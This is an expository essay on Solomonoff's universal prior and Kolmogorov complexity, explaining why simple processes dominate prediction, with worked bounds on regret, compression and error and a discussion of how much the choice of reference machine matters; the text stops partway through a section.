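# Why simple processes should dominate prediction under a universal prior, and when additive constants decide the winner

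## Programs, description length and the universal prior

A universal prior assigns a probability to every possible sequence of data before any of the data arrive. Every computer program that could have produced a given sequence contributes to its probability, with a weight that halves for each extra bit of program length, so short programs carry most of the weight. Ray Solomonoff proposed the idea in 1960 as a general account of induction, which is reasoning from past observations to what to expect next. Algorithmic information theory, the field that grew from his proposal, also includes a measure of how complex a single object is. The prior and this measure have led to the argument that any sequence worth predicting ought to come from a simple process, since complex processes are individually improbable under the prior. Some of the argument's difficulties are already visible in the definitions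 it relies on.

### Bits, predictions and log loss

A predictor sees a sequence of bits one at a time. Before each bit, it uses all the earlier ones to state a probability that the next will be a 1. In *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, Solomonoff (1964) considered only the problem of extrapolating a very long sequence of symbols, because he thought almost all problems of induction could be put in that form.

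Gács and Vitányi (2011), in *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009*, trace the question to the 1956 Dartmouth summer conference. John McCarthy, one of the organisers, had suggested that every mathematical problem amounts to finding an input that makes a given machine produce a desired output. Solomonoff offered the continuation of a sequence as a problem that did not fit. McCarthy wondered whether, if a machine were seen to produce the first part of the sequence, its further output would not be a reasonable extrapolation. The participants did not pursue the idea then, but it comes close to the theory Solomonoff later built.

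A predictor that gives a probability for each next bit also gives one for every finite sequence, which is the product of the probabilities it gave to the sequence's bits. A predictor that always assigns 50 per cent, for example, gives each sequence of n bits the probability 2^-n. Conversely, a prior over finite sequences is a complete forecasting method, because the probability that a given bit comes next is the probability of the sequence so far with that bit added, divided by the probability of the sequence so far.

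Log loss scores such forecasts by giving each bit a penalty equal to minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the predictor assigned to the bit that occurred. The penalty is zero if the predictor was certain and right, one bit if it gave the actual outcome a probability of 50 per cent, ten bits if it gave 1 in 1,024, and infinite if it gave zero. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the penalties over a sequence add up to minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to the whole sequence. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) uses this identity to derive the regret of one predictor relative to another, which is its extra total log loss on the same sequence. This regret equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two predictors' probabilities for the sequence.

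If two predictors begin as equally credible, Bayes' rule doubles the odds in favour of one for each bit it is ahead. A lead of three bits gives odds of 8 to 1, ten bits gives 1,024 to 1, and twenty bits gives about a million to one. A useful measure is a predictor's gain over coin-flipping, the number of bits it saves on a sequence compared with always predicting 50 per cent.

### The reference machine and its programs

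A program here is a finite string of bits that a machine reads as instructions. Some machines are universal, meaning they can imitate any other machine once they have read a description of it. In the notation of Gács and Vitányi, if U is universal, then for every machine T there is a fixed string r such that, for every program p, U given r followed by p produces whatever T produces from p alone. An ordinary programming language is universal in the same sense if it can host an interpreter for any other language. The reference machine is the universal machine chosen for measuring program lengths, and every length below depends on that choice.

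The natural way to weight programs by length is to give each n-bit program a weight of 2^-n, the probability that n tosses of a fair coin produce it. But there are 2^n strings of n bits, so the strings of each length have a total weight of 1, and the sum over all lengths is infinite. Solomonoff's first report, in 1960, dealt with this by multiplying each weight by an extra factor that shrinks with length, a repair that Gács and Vitányi describe as ad hoc.

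The cleaner solution is to require that programs be prefix-free, which means that no program is the beginning of another. The chance that an endless run of coin tosses begins with a particular 20-bit program is 2^-20. Because the run can begin with at most one program, the chances for all programs add up to at most 1, a result known as Kraft's inequality. The sum may be less than 1 because, as *Information vs Dimension* (2024) notes, the programs need not cover every possible run of tosses.

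Prefix-free programs have to mark their own end, which takes a few extra bits. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* uses a scheme like this one. To transmit the six bits 101100, the sender writes their length in binary, 110, and puts in front of it as many ones as it has digits, followed by a zero. The result is 1110, then 110, then 101100. A machine reading from the left counts three ones before the zero, reads the next three bits as the length six, and stops after six more bits. Leonid Levin, Péter Gács and Gregory Chaitin introduced the measure of complexity built on prefix-free programs in 1974 and 1975, and *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) ranks it as the most successful variant.

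### Two quantities, K and M

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x, K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes the reference machine output x and stop. A long row of zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, whereas an irregular string has no description shorter than itself. The weight 2^-K(x) behaves like a prior that favours simple strings, and *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* calls it "a rigorous form of Occam's razor".

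A second quantity, the universal prior M(x), is more convenient for prediction. It is the probability that the reference machine's output begins with x when its program is an endless sequence of fair coin tosses. The machine must be monotone, which means that it reads its input from left to right, writes output as it goes, and never erases any of it. M(x) is the sum of 2^-n over all input strings that are just long enough to make the machine print x, where n is the length of each string. The predicted probability that a symbol y will follow x is then M(xy)/M(x).

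For example, let x be the 64-bit string 0101…01. Suppose that on some reference machine a 20-bit program prints 01 forever, while a 72-bit program, made up of an 8-bit instruction followed by the 64 bits of x, prints x and stops. Both outputs begin with x, but the programs have weights 2^-20 and 2^-72, so the shorter one gets 2^52, or about 4.5 × 10^15, times as much weight.

M(x) is at least 2^-20 because the repeating program alone contributes that much, so a predictor that uses M has a total log loss of at most 20 bits over the sequence. Coin-flipping loses 64 bits, at least 44 more. If the quoting program were the only one available, the loss would be 72 bits, eight more than coin-flipping, so storing the data in a program does not improve prediction.

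The shortest program that reproduces the data and then breaks the pattern limits how confident M can be that the next bit is a 0. Suppose that "print 01 thirty-two times, then print ones for ever" takes 35 bits. It is 15 bits longer than the simple repeating program, so its prior weight is 32,768 times smaller. Those odds still strongly favour a 0, but they are far lower than the factor of 2^52, which comes from comparing the repeating program with one that quotes the data.

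A process, meaning a computable rule that generates a sequence, can be probabilistic. The first coin tosses may encode such a rule, and the later tosses then supply its random events. Gács and Vitányi give the example of a sequence whose even-numbered bits are the binary digits of pi and whose odd-numbered bits are random. The rule is short even though the sequence is not compressible as a whole, and M's predictions approach certainty for the even-numbered bits and one half for the odd-numbered ones. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* proves that, in general, drawing a sequence from M is equivalent to drawing a process, with more weight on those with short descriptions, and then using it to generate the sequence.

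M also differs from a rule that uses only the shortest program, because it adds up all the programs that fit. The two stay close, though. Leaving constants aside, Gács and Vitányi place minus the logarithm of M(x) between the length of the shortest suitable program and that length minus twice its own logarithm. For a 1,000-bit program, the gap is at most about 20 bits, which is small relative to the program's length but corresponds to a factor of about a million in probability.

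### Most strings have no short program

Patterned strings such as 0101…01 are rare. If a program is at least c bits shorter than the n-bit string it outputs, its weight is at least 2^-(n-c). The weights of all programs sum to at most 1, so there are at most 2^(n-c) such programs, and each outputs a single string. Since there are 2^n strings of n bits, at most a fraction 2^-c of them can be compressed by c bits or more.

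So fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by ten bits, and at most one in 17 trillion by 44 bits. These limits hold for strings of any length and on any reference machine, although the choice of machine affects which strings are compressible. A page of coin-toss results will almost certainly have no description much shorter than the page itself.

### Neither K nor M is computable

The complexity function K(x) cannot be effectively calculated, as Kolmogorov (1968) concluded in *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, the English translation of his 1965 paper. We could try to find K(x) by running every program shorter than x and noting which ones print x, but some of those programs run forever, and no general method can tell which.

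A proof by contradiction shows that no program can compute K. Suppose a program of one million bits could. A slightly longer program could then use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds two million bits. But this second program would be a description of that string in little more than a million bits, so the string's complexity could not exceed two million.

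We can still approximate both quantities. Any successful compression of x gives an upper bound on K(x), and further search can only lower that bound. We can approximate M(x) only from below, by running all possible inputs in parallel, a few steps at a time. Whenever an input yields an output that begins with x, we add its weight to a running total and leave out longer inputs that extend it. The total rises towards M(x), but we never know how much is still missing, because a short program that has printed nothing so far may still print x later.

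Forecasts are even harder to estimate. A forecast is the ratio of two such rising totals, so its estimate may go up or down as the calculation proceeds. Sterkenburg observes that when a quantity is approximated from below, each estimate is at least known to improve on the last, but that forecasts lack even this guarantee.

Changing the definition would not remove this obstacle. In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam published an argument against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic which, in Sterkenburg's simplified form, applies to any predictor that a computer can run. We can build a sequence by choosing, at each step, a bit to which the predictor gives a probability of one half or less. The predictor then loses at least one bit per step, so it never does better than coin-flipping. A program that contains the predictor can generate this sequence, so the sequence is computable, and M's total loss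 on it stays below the length of that program. M's forecasts are therefore not computable, and for every practical substitute for M there is a computable sequence on which the substitute never does better than coin-flipping.

### Lost probability

For an ordinary probability assignment, the probability of x equals the probability of x followed by 0 plus that of x followed by 1. Under M, the probabilities of the two continuations may add up to less than M(x), but never more. Mathematicians call such an assignment a semimeasure.

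The missing probability belongs to programs that print x and then nothing more, either because they stop or because they run forever without printing. In the example, the quoting program adds 2^-72 to M(x) and nothing to either continuation, which is a trivial loss. A program that prints 01 thirty-two times and stops might take 30 bits, and the loss from it would be about a thousandth of M(x).

Some writers interpret the leak as the chance that the sequence, or the universe, comes to an end. Sterkenburg is unconvinced and treats it as a formal necessity. By Putnam's argument, no computable probability assignment can match all the others to within a fixed factor. The class of semimeasures approachable from below does contain an element that matches all its other members in this way, namely M. The leak bothered Solomonoff, who preferred to rescale M into a proper probability and had a long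 technical dispute with Levin and Robert Solovay about doing so. The rescaled version is no longer approachable from below. Gács and Vitányi report that Solovay proved around 1992 that every such rescaling changes the relative probabilities of some continuations by more than any constant factor. Solomonoff later showed that under his own version, when the data come from a computable source, the expected size of these changes quickly falls towards zero as the sequence grows.

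### Origins, and the two claims

Three people arrived at the central idea separately and for different reasons. Solomonoff, who had attended Carnap's lectures in Chicago, wanted prior probabilities for Bayes' rule, and he used complexity as an auxiliary quantity in his 1960 report and 1964 papers. He warned in 1964 that he offered few rigorous results. Andrei Kolmogorov, whose paper appeared in 1965, wanted to measure the information in an individual object, such as a novel, without treating it as a random draw from a set of possible novels. Chaitin gave a proper definition at the end of a 1969 paper. Solomonoff's work attracted little notice until Kolmogorov began to cite it in 1968, when the measure was already becoming known by Kolmogorov's name. Levin, Kolmogorov's student, made the prior rigorous in 1970 and 1971. He defined M through monotone machines and proved that it dominates every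 rival in its class, meaning that M gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the rival gives it.

Two claims rest on these foundations. The first is that simple processes dominate prediction. If a predictor can do substantially better than coin-flipping on a sequence, a short program underlies that sequence, and a forecaster who starts from M will find the regularity with an extra loss limited by the program's length. The second is the invariance theorem, which states that the choice of reference machine matters only up to an additive constant that does not grow with the data.

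Kolmogorov conceded that nobody could remove the additive constant without some arbitrary choice, but he supposed that reasonable machines would disagree by hundreds of bits rather than tens of thousands, so that the complexity of *War and Peace* would be practically unique. He may well be right for a text of that length. But between two rival predictors, a disagreement of one hundred bits amounts to odds of about 10^30 to 1.

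## Showing that predictable strings come from simple processes

### Random strings and random programs

Suppose that an unknown process has printed one hundred 1s. Fair coin tosses produce that string with probability 2^-100, about 10^-30, but they produce every other string of the same length with the same probability, so the figure does not explain why this string looks suspicious. The Scholarpedia article *Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitányi, 2007) credits Laplace with observing, around 1800, that a simple deterministic cause seems far more likely. The universal prior puts a number on that preference, which Laplace could not do. If a 15-bit program prints 1s forever, random programs produce the string with probability at least 2^-15. Someone who initially considered coin tosses and a random program equally likely sources should now favour the random program by at least 2^85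 to 1.

Hutter and colleagues conclude that, if computable processes generate what we observe, "patterns which result from simple processes are relatively likely", whereas those that require a very complex process are relatively unlikely. In *Understanding and justifying Solomonoff induction*, a dialogue posted on the LessWrong forum, one speaker quotes this statement to defend Occam's razor. He argues that no machine has to be computing our universe, as long as it behaves as if it were computable. He also borrows the physicist Seth Lloyd's contrast between monkeys at typewriters and monkeys at computers. A monkey with a two-key typewriter has a chance of 2^-1,000,000 of typing the first million binary digits of pi. If a 500-bit program computes those digits, a monkey at a computer has a chance of at least 2^-500 of producing them. Both chances are negligible, so "relatively likely" means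 only more likely than patterns that require complex processes, and any particular simple pattern may still be very unlikely.

In *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, Leon Lang makes fewer assumptions. Lang assumes that a computation generated our world and, because we do not know which one, that its program consists of uniformly random bits. If history consisted of uniformly random bits, we could learn nothing about the future from the past, and the doubts about induction that Lang traces from Sextus Empiricus to Hume would be justified. If only the program is random, processes with short descriptions are more likely, so we can learn from the past.

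Lang's notion of simplicity is slightly wider than the usual one. The weight of a process is the total probability of all its descriptions, so a process with no short description can still gain weight from an enormous number of long ones.

Both versions compare the probabilities of patterns. The claim about prediction depends on which sequences a predictor can do well on, and we can't yet determine this from either version.

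### The limit on any predictor's gain

We can make "worth predicting" exact by measuring a predictor's gain over coin-flipping. Let P(x) be the probability that a predictor P gives to an n-bit string x. P's total log loss on x is −log2 P(x) bits, and coin-flipping loses n bits, so P's gain is n + log2 P(x) bits.

A gain of at least k bits therefore requires P(x) to be at least 2^(k-n). The probabilities P gives to n-bit strings add up to at most 1, so at most 2^(n-k) strings can have a probability that high. Since there are 2^n strings, P gains at least k bits on at most a 2^-k share of them. For a gain of 20 bits, the share is at most one in 1,048,576. This bound holds for strings of any length and for any method of prediction, computable or not.

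A predictor that always gives a 1 a probability of 90 per cent gains at least 20 bits on a 100-bit string only if the string has at most 20 zeros. About one string in 1.8 billion has so few zeros, which is well within the limit. A more sophisticated predictor would do well on different strings and could come closer to the limit, but could not exceed it.

So most strings defeat any given predictor. To show that the exceptions have short descriptions, we need the universal prior. Suppose that P is computable and that its description takes d bits on the reference machine. The machine can read this description and then use further coin tosses to draw a sequence according to P's probabilities. The first d tosses match the description with probability 2^-d, and the later ones then produce x with probability P(x). M(x) counts every way of producing x, so it is at least 2^-d × P(x). Taking logarithms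 gives

gain of P on x ≤ n + log2 M(x) + d.

The first two terms on the right are M's gain. A computable predictor's gain on any string can therefore exceed M's by at most a constant, the length of the predictor's description.

A large gain also lets us write a shorter program for the string, using arithmetic coding. We divide the interval from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each n-bit string, each as long as the probability P gives its string. We can then identify x by a binary fraction precise enough to stay inside x's segment, which takes at most two bits more than minus log2 P(x). If P gains k bits on x, then P's description followed by the fraction is a program of at most n - k + d + 2 bits from which the reference machine can reconstruct x.

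Suppose a 3,000-bit forecasting rule gains 50,000 bits on a record of one million bits. The record then has a program of at most 953,002 bits, which saves 46,998. Predictable records are therefore compressible, and by the counting argument of the previous section, at most a 2^-46,998 share of million-bit strings can be compressed that much. Only 3,000 bits of the program describe the rule, while most of the program encodes what the rule failed to predict. If we take the rule to be the process and the other bits to be noise, the process is simple even though the record is not.

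The additive constant has to stay in the calculation because a predictor can be chosen after seeing the data. A predictor that stores x gains all n bits on it, but its description is at least about as long as the shortest program for x, so its success is no evidence that x is compressible. We can prevent this by fixing the predictor in advance or by subtracting its description length from its gain. Say a predictor succeeds only if its gain exceeds its description length by at least k bits. A predictor with a d-bit description then succeeds on at most a 2^-(k+d) share of strings. By Kraft's inequality, these shares add up to at most 2^-k over all computable predictors. So even if we search through all of them after seeing the data, we will find one that gains at least 20 bits more than its description length for at most one string in 1,048,576.

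### Simple compared with what?

The result concerns programs that are shorter than the data but may still be very long. Suppose that a law determines a record of one billion bits, and that the law's shortest description is a million bits, about as much as 20,000 words of plain text. A predictor that contains the law gains all one billion bits, or about 999 million after we subtract its length. The record is extremely compressible, yet few people would call the law simple. The argument rules out only a law about as long as the record itself.

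Successful prediction shows that a process is short compared with the data, but not that it is short in absolute terms, since a longer record allows for a longer process. The bound therefore doesn't let us infer that the laws of physics must fit on a page because physics predicts well. That conclusion may be true, but the evidence for it is the brevity of the laws physicists have written down.

The universe and our observations of it can also differ in complexity. Lang points out that we do not see the whole history of the universe, so a program that predicts our observations must include our location in time and space as well as the laws. Even if a short program generates the universe, the program for our observations could therefore be much longer. Conversely, an observer in a complicated universe may see only a regular part of it, and those observations would be compressible whatever the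 rest was like.

### Rare one by one, but numerous

Each complex process has a tiny prior probability, but there are a great many of them. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight but doubles the number of possible bit strings, so the low probability of each complex process doesn't show that they are unlikely as a group.

The average complexity of a string drawn from the discrete universal distribution is infinite, which shows how evenly these effects are matched. This distribution gives each string x the probability that a random prefix-free program prints x and stops. By a theorem of Levin's that Hutter and colleagues cite, minus the logarithm of this probability equals K(x) up to an additive constant. The average complexity therefore differs by a bounded amount from the distribution's Shannon entropy, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability, and that entropy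 is infinite. *Infinite entropy of universal prior and its implications for our universe* (Leuenberger, 2025), a post to a mailing list on algorithmic information theory, cites an exercise in Li and Vitányi's textbook *An Introduction to Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* for the infinite entropy. *The Tsallis entropy and the Shannon entropy of a universal probability* (2008) proves it for every universal probability, so it holds for any choice of reference machine.

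Programs that copy a block of bits and stop show where the infinity comes from. Suppose the copying instruction takes 8 bits and the program then encodes the block's length as in the previous section, with L ones, a zero, and the L binary digits of the length.

1. There are 2^(L-1) lengths with L digits, and a random program announces each of them with probability 2^-(2L+9). Together they have probability 2^-(L+10).
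2. Each such block has at least 2^(L-1) bits, and at least half of all blocks of a given length have no program shorter than themselves.
3. The blocks whose lengths have L digits therefore add at least ½ × 2^(L-1) × 2^-(L+10), or 2^-12, to the average complexity.

This contribution is the same for every L. As L has no upper limit, the total is infinite.

Leuenberger noticed that this creates a problem for inferring simple laws of physics from the universal prior. If our universe is a draw from the prior, its expected complexity is infinite, so it is unclear why its laws must be simple. He suggests that the high entropy might come from random noise in a simple probabilistic theory. That fits the copying programs, which have a short rule and all their complexity in the block. But if we change the instruction so that the program repeats its block forever, the block becomes a law that predicts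 every bit after the first repetition. The same calculation applies with small corrections, so the average complexity of laws is also infinite.

Aram Ebtekar replied on the list that an expected value is relevant only when the law of large numbers applies, for instance when there are many independent samples. He would look instead at the probability that the complexity is high. This seems right for a single universe, and it preserves part of the original claim. In the example, the expected value is infinite, but a random program repeats a block of 524,288 bits or more with probability 2^-29, about one in 537 million.

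These odds depend on the kind of program. The repeating programs get this probability from one way of writing down lengths, and other programs can encode great lengths in fewer bits. By dominance, the universal distribution contains a fixed fraction of every computable distribution, including those that spread much of their probability over enormous objects. The chance of a complexity above N therefore tends to zero as N grows, but in the long run more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero. Very complex processes are unlikely as a group, but far less unlikely than the weight of any one of them suggests.

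### What every prior already implies

Some defenders of Occam's razor try to justify it without random programs. Their argument, which one commenter on *Understanding and justifying Solomonoff induction* credits to a note by Shalizi, begins with any assignment of probabilities to a countably infinite list of hypotheses. At most 1,000 hypotheses can have a probability of 1/1,000 or more, since otherwise the total would exceed 1. If the hypotheses are programs, every program longer than the longest of these must have a probability below 1/1,000. The same holds for any other threshold, so sufficiently long programs are improbable under any prior.

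The proof is valid, but it establishes much less than Occam's razor. We normally use the razor to choose between two particular hypotheses, and the tail argument does not rank any pair. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that swapping the probabilities within infinitely many pairs of programs still leaves a legitimate prior. The argument also does not show where the decline begins. A prior could give half its probability to a single program of a billion bits, divide the rest among all the others, and still satisfy the conclusion.

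The proof does not depend on program length. If we number all programs in an arbitrary order, the same reasoning shows that programs far enough down the list are improbable. Length works because only finitely many programs have any given length, and position in the list works for the same reason, since each position holds only one program. Yet nobody would treat a place far down such a list as evidence against a hypothesis.

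One commenter illustrated this with a thought experiment about a finite universe. Suppose we learn that the universe can hold only so much information and will never run a program above some maximum length. There are then finitely many programs, and we can give them all equal probability or even favour the longest. Prediction by Bayes' rule would still work, so the commenter concluded that the preference for short programs comes only from allowing infinitely many. A second participant agreed that Occam's razor would not apply in such a universe. The first found this absurd, because a principle for reasoning here and now should not depend on whether space is discrete at the smallest scales. Whether the preference for short programs matters to the guarantees for M is a question about how much error the predictor makes while learning.

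Part of this disagreement comes from whether we give equal probability to program strings or to the distinct rules they encode. Suppose we run every 100-bit string as a program on a machine that ignores whatever follows a complete program. A rule that needs only 20 bits then occupies 2^80 of the 2^100 strings, about one in a million, whereas a rule that needs all 100 bits occupies just one. If all strings are equally likely, this favours the short rule by 2^80 to 1. The preference disappears only if we give equal probability to each distinct rule, however many strings encode it. A limit on program length therefore doesn't remove Occam's razor by itself.

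### Is a random program a fair starting point?

Lang makes all programs equally likely, bit by bit. A critic can reply that making all histories equally likely is no more arbitrary, and that prediction is then hopeless. The no-free-lunch theorems formalize this reply. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a version for classification, in which an algorithm sees the correct labels of some items and has to guess the rest. Averaged evenly over all possible labellings, every algorithm has the same expected error rate, which is one half if there are two labels, because the labels it has seen carry no information about the others. People often cite such theorems to argue that no general-purpose learning method can exist.

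Lattimore and Hutter reply that the even average is itself a strong assumption. Even if people have seen a blue sky for a thousand years, an even weighting of all possible colour histories makes green just as likely as blue tomorrow. Anyone who adopts this weighting has assumed that past observations don't help predict future ones, and the theorem only derives a consequence of that assumption.

They then replace the even average with M, rescaled into a proper probability, and prove that some algorithm has an expected error rate below one half. The proof fixes the number of unlabelled items and lets the total number grow. If every label seen so far is a 1, the algorithm predicts 1s for the rest. Otherwise it always guesses 0 or always guesses 1, whichever has the lower expected error, which is at most one half. As the total grows, the all-1s labelling keeps a fixed share of the prior probability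 while the other labellings that begin the same way lose theirs, so the algorithm's overall expected error falls below one half.

Lattimore and Hutter's proposition is enough to show that the theorem does not hold under a universal prior. However, they cite a 2001 result by Schumacher, Vose and Whitley that some uneven priors still leave all algorithms tied. The proposition is only a weak reason to expect good predictions, and Lattimore and Hutter call it "extremely weak". The advantage may be tiny, and the proof obtains it from a single constant pattern.

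Their second result is more useful because it concerns each problem separately. It covers an algorithm that chooses the simplest labelling consistent with the labels it has seen. If the items are numerous and simple to describe, and a small random share of them is labelled, the error rate is at most about twice the complexity of the true labelling divided by the number of labelled items. For a true labelling with a complexity of 500 bits and 100,000 labelled items, this bound is 1 per cent. The approximation omits additive constants, which they expect to be around 100 to 500 bits each on a natural machine.

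Choosing the examples at random is important. Suppose the items are the sixteen 4-bit strings in order and each one's label is its first bit. If the algorithm is given only the first eight labels, all 0, the simplest consistent labelling is 0 throughout, which is wrong for every remaining item. A simple rule therefore does not guarantee good predictions from every set of examples. Lattimore and Hutter add that, in an example this small, the choice of reference machine can also have a large effect.

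They defend the preference for simplicity as a universal bias, because it favours structured problems over unstructured ones without favouring any one kind of structure. This is true only up to an additive constant. A machine with a built-in instruction for some pattern can produce that pattern with a short program, and someone who knew which patterns were coming could build the machine to suit them. One speaker in the LessWrong dialogue raises a similar objection, asking why the universe should not run on an odd machine that usually follows each 0 with a huge number of 1s. The other starts to answer that we should assume the simplest machine, then realises that he is using Occam's razor to justify Occam's razor. Lang does not claim to have solved this problem. He regards the random-program assumption as probably no more than a useful model, finds its dependence on a particular machine unnatural,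 and is unsure whether the universe is discrete and computed at all.

However, the evidence counts against the assumption that strings are random. If they were, a predictor fixed in advance would have at most a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of gaining 20 bits, yet people achieve such gains every day. Hutter and colleagues give the example of Quicksort, a common method of sorting lists. Its average running time is roughly proportional to n log n if all orderings of n items are equally likely, but rises to the worst case, proportional to n², if the orderings follow the universal distribution. They note that simple orderings are often more likely in practice and that experiments appear to confirm the slowdown.

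Such evidence counts heavily against the hypothesis that strings are random. It does not establish that programs are random, because any prior that gives enough weight to the regularities we find would pass the same test. The case for M over those priors has to rest on how well M predicts when we do not know which regularities to expect.

The no-free-lunch theorem gives one reason to expect structure. If all labellings are equally likely, an algorithm that expects simplicity makes as many errors on average as any other, so expecting simplicity does no harm. Under log loss, a forecaster who uses M on random strings does worse on average than coin-flipping. But because coin-flipping is a computable predictor, the extra loss is at most the length of coin-flipping's description.

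## Calculating what a universal predictor loses while it learns

A predictor that uses M starts with no information about which process produces its data, so a predictor designed for that process will do better at first. The previous section showed that, on any sequence, a computable predictor's gain exceeds M's by at most the length of that predictor's description. This limit is a special case of a theorem about mixtures of predictors. We can use the theorem to calculate how much M loses while learning each process and to see how much of the guarantee depends on short programs.

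### The regret theorem

Take a finite or endless list of predictors and give each a positive weight, so that the weights add up to at most 1. The mixture Q gives a sequence x the weighted sum of the probabilities that the listed predictors give it. If P is any predictor on the list and w is its weight, then:

1. Q(x) ≥ w × P(x), because this is one term of the sum and no other term is negative.
2. −log2 Q(x) ≤ −log2 P(x) − log2 w, taking logarithms and reversing the signs.
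3. Q's regret against P on x is therefore at most −log2 w, since a predictor's total log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to x.

The proof works for any sequence, whatever its length or origin. Sterkenburg points out that we therefore don't need to assume that nature is computable, only that the competing forecasters are. This is plausible for any forecasting method that people can carry out.

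The mixture's forecast is a weighted average of the individual forecasts. After each bit, we multiply every predictor's weight by the probability it assigned to that bit, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. Suppose one predictor always assigns a probability of 90 per cent to a 1, another always assigns 50 per cent, and each starts with a weight of one half. The mixture's regret against either never exceeds one bit. If the first ten bits are all 1s, the mixture loses 2.516 bits and the better predictor loses 1.520, a regret of 0.996 bits, of which 0.61 comes from the first two observations. By the end, the better predictor has 99.7 per cent of the weight, and the mixture's forecast is almost the same as that predictor's.

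With 1,024 forecasters of equal weight, the mixture loses at most ten bits more than the best forecaster over the whole sequence. Ten bits is also enough to specify in advance which of the 1,024 forecasters is best.

### Complexity as the price of learning

If the list contains every computable process, each can be given a weight of 2^-K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies it. Kraft's inequality ensures that the weights add up to at most 1. The negative base-2 logarithm of each weight is K, so having to learn a process adds at most K bits to the predictor's total log loss. For a process with a K of 100, the extra loss is at most 100 bits, or 0.0001 bits per observation over a million observations. The same bound holds for M, which gives each process a weight of at least 2^-K.

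Solomonoff (2003), in *Three Kinds of Probabilistic Induction*, imagines asking a system questions about algebra until it makes few errors, then suddenly switching to linguistics. The system will surely begin to make large errors again, which is consistent with a fixed limit on its total error. Solomonoff explains that a source able to deal with both subjects has a much longer description than one that handles only algebra, so the limit is higher and allows for the new errors. A long run of good predictions therefore does not show that the learning is over, because the data may come from a more complex process and most of the errors made in learning it may be still to come.

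No predictor can avoid this loss in general. On average over all 2^1,000 sequences that begin with 1,000 arbitrary bits and continue with zeros, any predictor gets 500 of the first 1,000 guesses wrong and loses at least 1,000 bits. Each of these sequences has a program only slightly longer than 1,000 bits, so the upper limit on M's loss is close to the best possible average.

### Wrong guesses and squared errors

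For a deterministic process, a bound on log loss also bounds the number of wrong guesses. Suppose we always guess the bit to which M assigns the higher probability. If the guess is wrong, M assigned the actual bit a probability of at most one half, so the log loss at that step is at least one bit. A predictor that used the true law would have zero loss, so M's total loss is at most K bits and we make at most K wrong guesses. For a 100-bit law, we make at most 100 wrong guesses, even if the sequence never ends.

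This also follows from the weights. M(x) starts at 1 and falls by at least half with each wrong guess. The law's own program keeps it from falling below 2^-100, so the predictor can make at most 100 wrong guesses.

*Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* contains this argument and a theorem that also covers probabilistic processes. For a deterministic 100-bit law, the theorem allows about 139 wrong guesses, so the direct count gives a tighter bound. M takes longer to become highly confident than to guess correctly. It loses at least 0.0145 bits whenever it gives the actual bit a probability below 99 per cent, and since its total loss is at most 100 bits, this could happen almost 6,900 times.

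If the process is probabilistic, even a predictor that knows it will guess wrong at times, so the useful comparison is between M's probabilities and the true ones. At each step, take the difference between the probability that the predictor gives to a 1 and the probability that the process gives it. Square the difference and add up the squares over the whole sequence. Solomonoff's bound states that the expected total is less than

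½ × K × ln 2,

where ln 2, about 0.693, converts bits into natural logarithms. For a 100-bit process, the total is below 34.7.

The bound follows from the regret theorem. If the process gives a 1 the probability p and the predictor gives it q, the expected regret on that bit, in natural logarithms, is at least 2(p − q)² by Pinsker's inequality. Since the expected regrets add up to at most K ln 2, the expected values of (p − q)² add up to at most (K ln 2)/2. Solomonoff states the result for the rescaled version of M, whose probabilities for 0 and 1 always add up to 1. Rescaling never lowers the probability of a sequence, so the weights of the processes remain at least as large as before.

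Some authors count the squared differences for both symbols. In the binary case, an error of 0.1 in the probability of a 1 is also an error of 0.1 in the probability of a 0, so the total doubles. For a 100-bit process, the limit is then K ln 2, or 69.3, instead of the (K ln 2)/2, or 34.7, obtained by counting one symbol. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) counts both symbols and adds a constant to the limit.

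These totals are small over a long record. A total of 34.7 over a million predictions corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.6 percentage points between the forecast and the true probability. The bound is on an expected value, so an unlucky sequence may exceed it, but probably not by much. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) gives a stronger result for a related measure of error, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. The total for this measure exceeds K ln 2 by 20 or more with a probability of at most e^-10, about 1 in 22,000.

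Wrong guesses have no such fixed limit when the process is noisy. Under another of Hutter's bounds, the square root of M's expected number of wrong guesses exceeds that of a predictor that knows the process by at most √(2K ln 2), which is 11.8 for a 100-bit process. If the informed predictor's expected number is 10,000, M's is at most about 12,500. If it is a million, M's is at most 2.4 per cent higher, so the proportional excess shrinks even though the number of extra errors may grow.

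All these bounds limit the total error, not when the errors occur. Solomonoff concludes from his bound that the errors in individual bits must decrease faster than 1/n, where n is the length of the data. This is right in the long run, because errors that stayed near 1/n would add up to infinity, but there can be exceptions at particular points. Hutter stresses that after a given number of observations, the total bounds guarantee nothing about the next one.

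Hutter illustrates this with a sequence of n ones. Up to a constant factor, the probability M gives to a 0 coming next is 2^-K(n). A program that prints ones up to a certain point and then changes is shorter if that point is easy to specify. Since 2^20 has a much shorter description than most numbers of similar size, M gives a 0 a higher probability after 2^20 ones than after most nearby numbers of ones. Hutter finds this odd but not absurd, since people did expect software to fail on 1 January 2000. These peaks in the probability of a 0 cannot be too frequent or too high, because their sum over all n is finite.

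### When the guarantee is empty

The regret theorem applies to any computable rival, however complex, so it covers an expert human forecaster if a computer could simulate the expert. If the simulation needs a program of 10^9 bits (125 megabytes), M's total loss may exceed the expert's, but by at most 10^9 bits.

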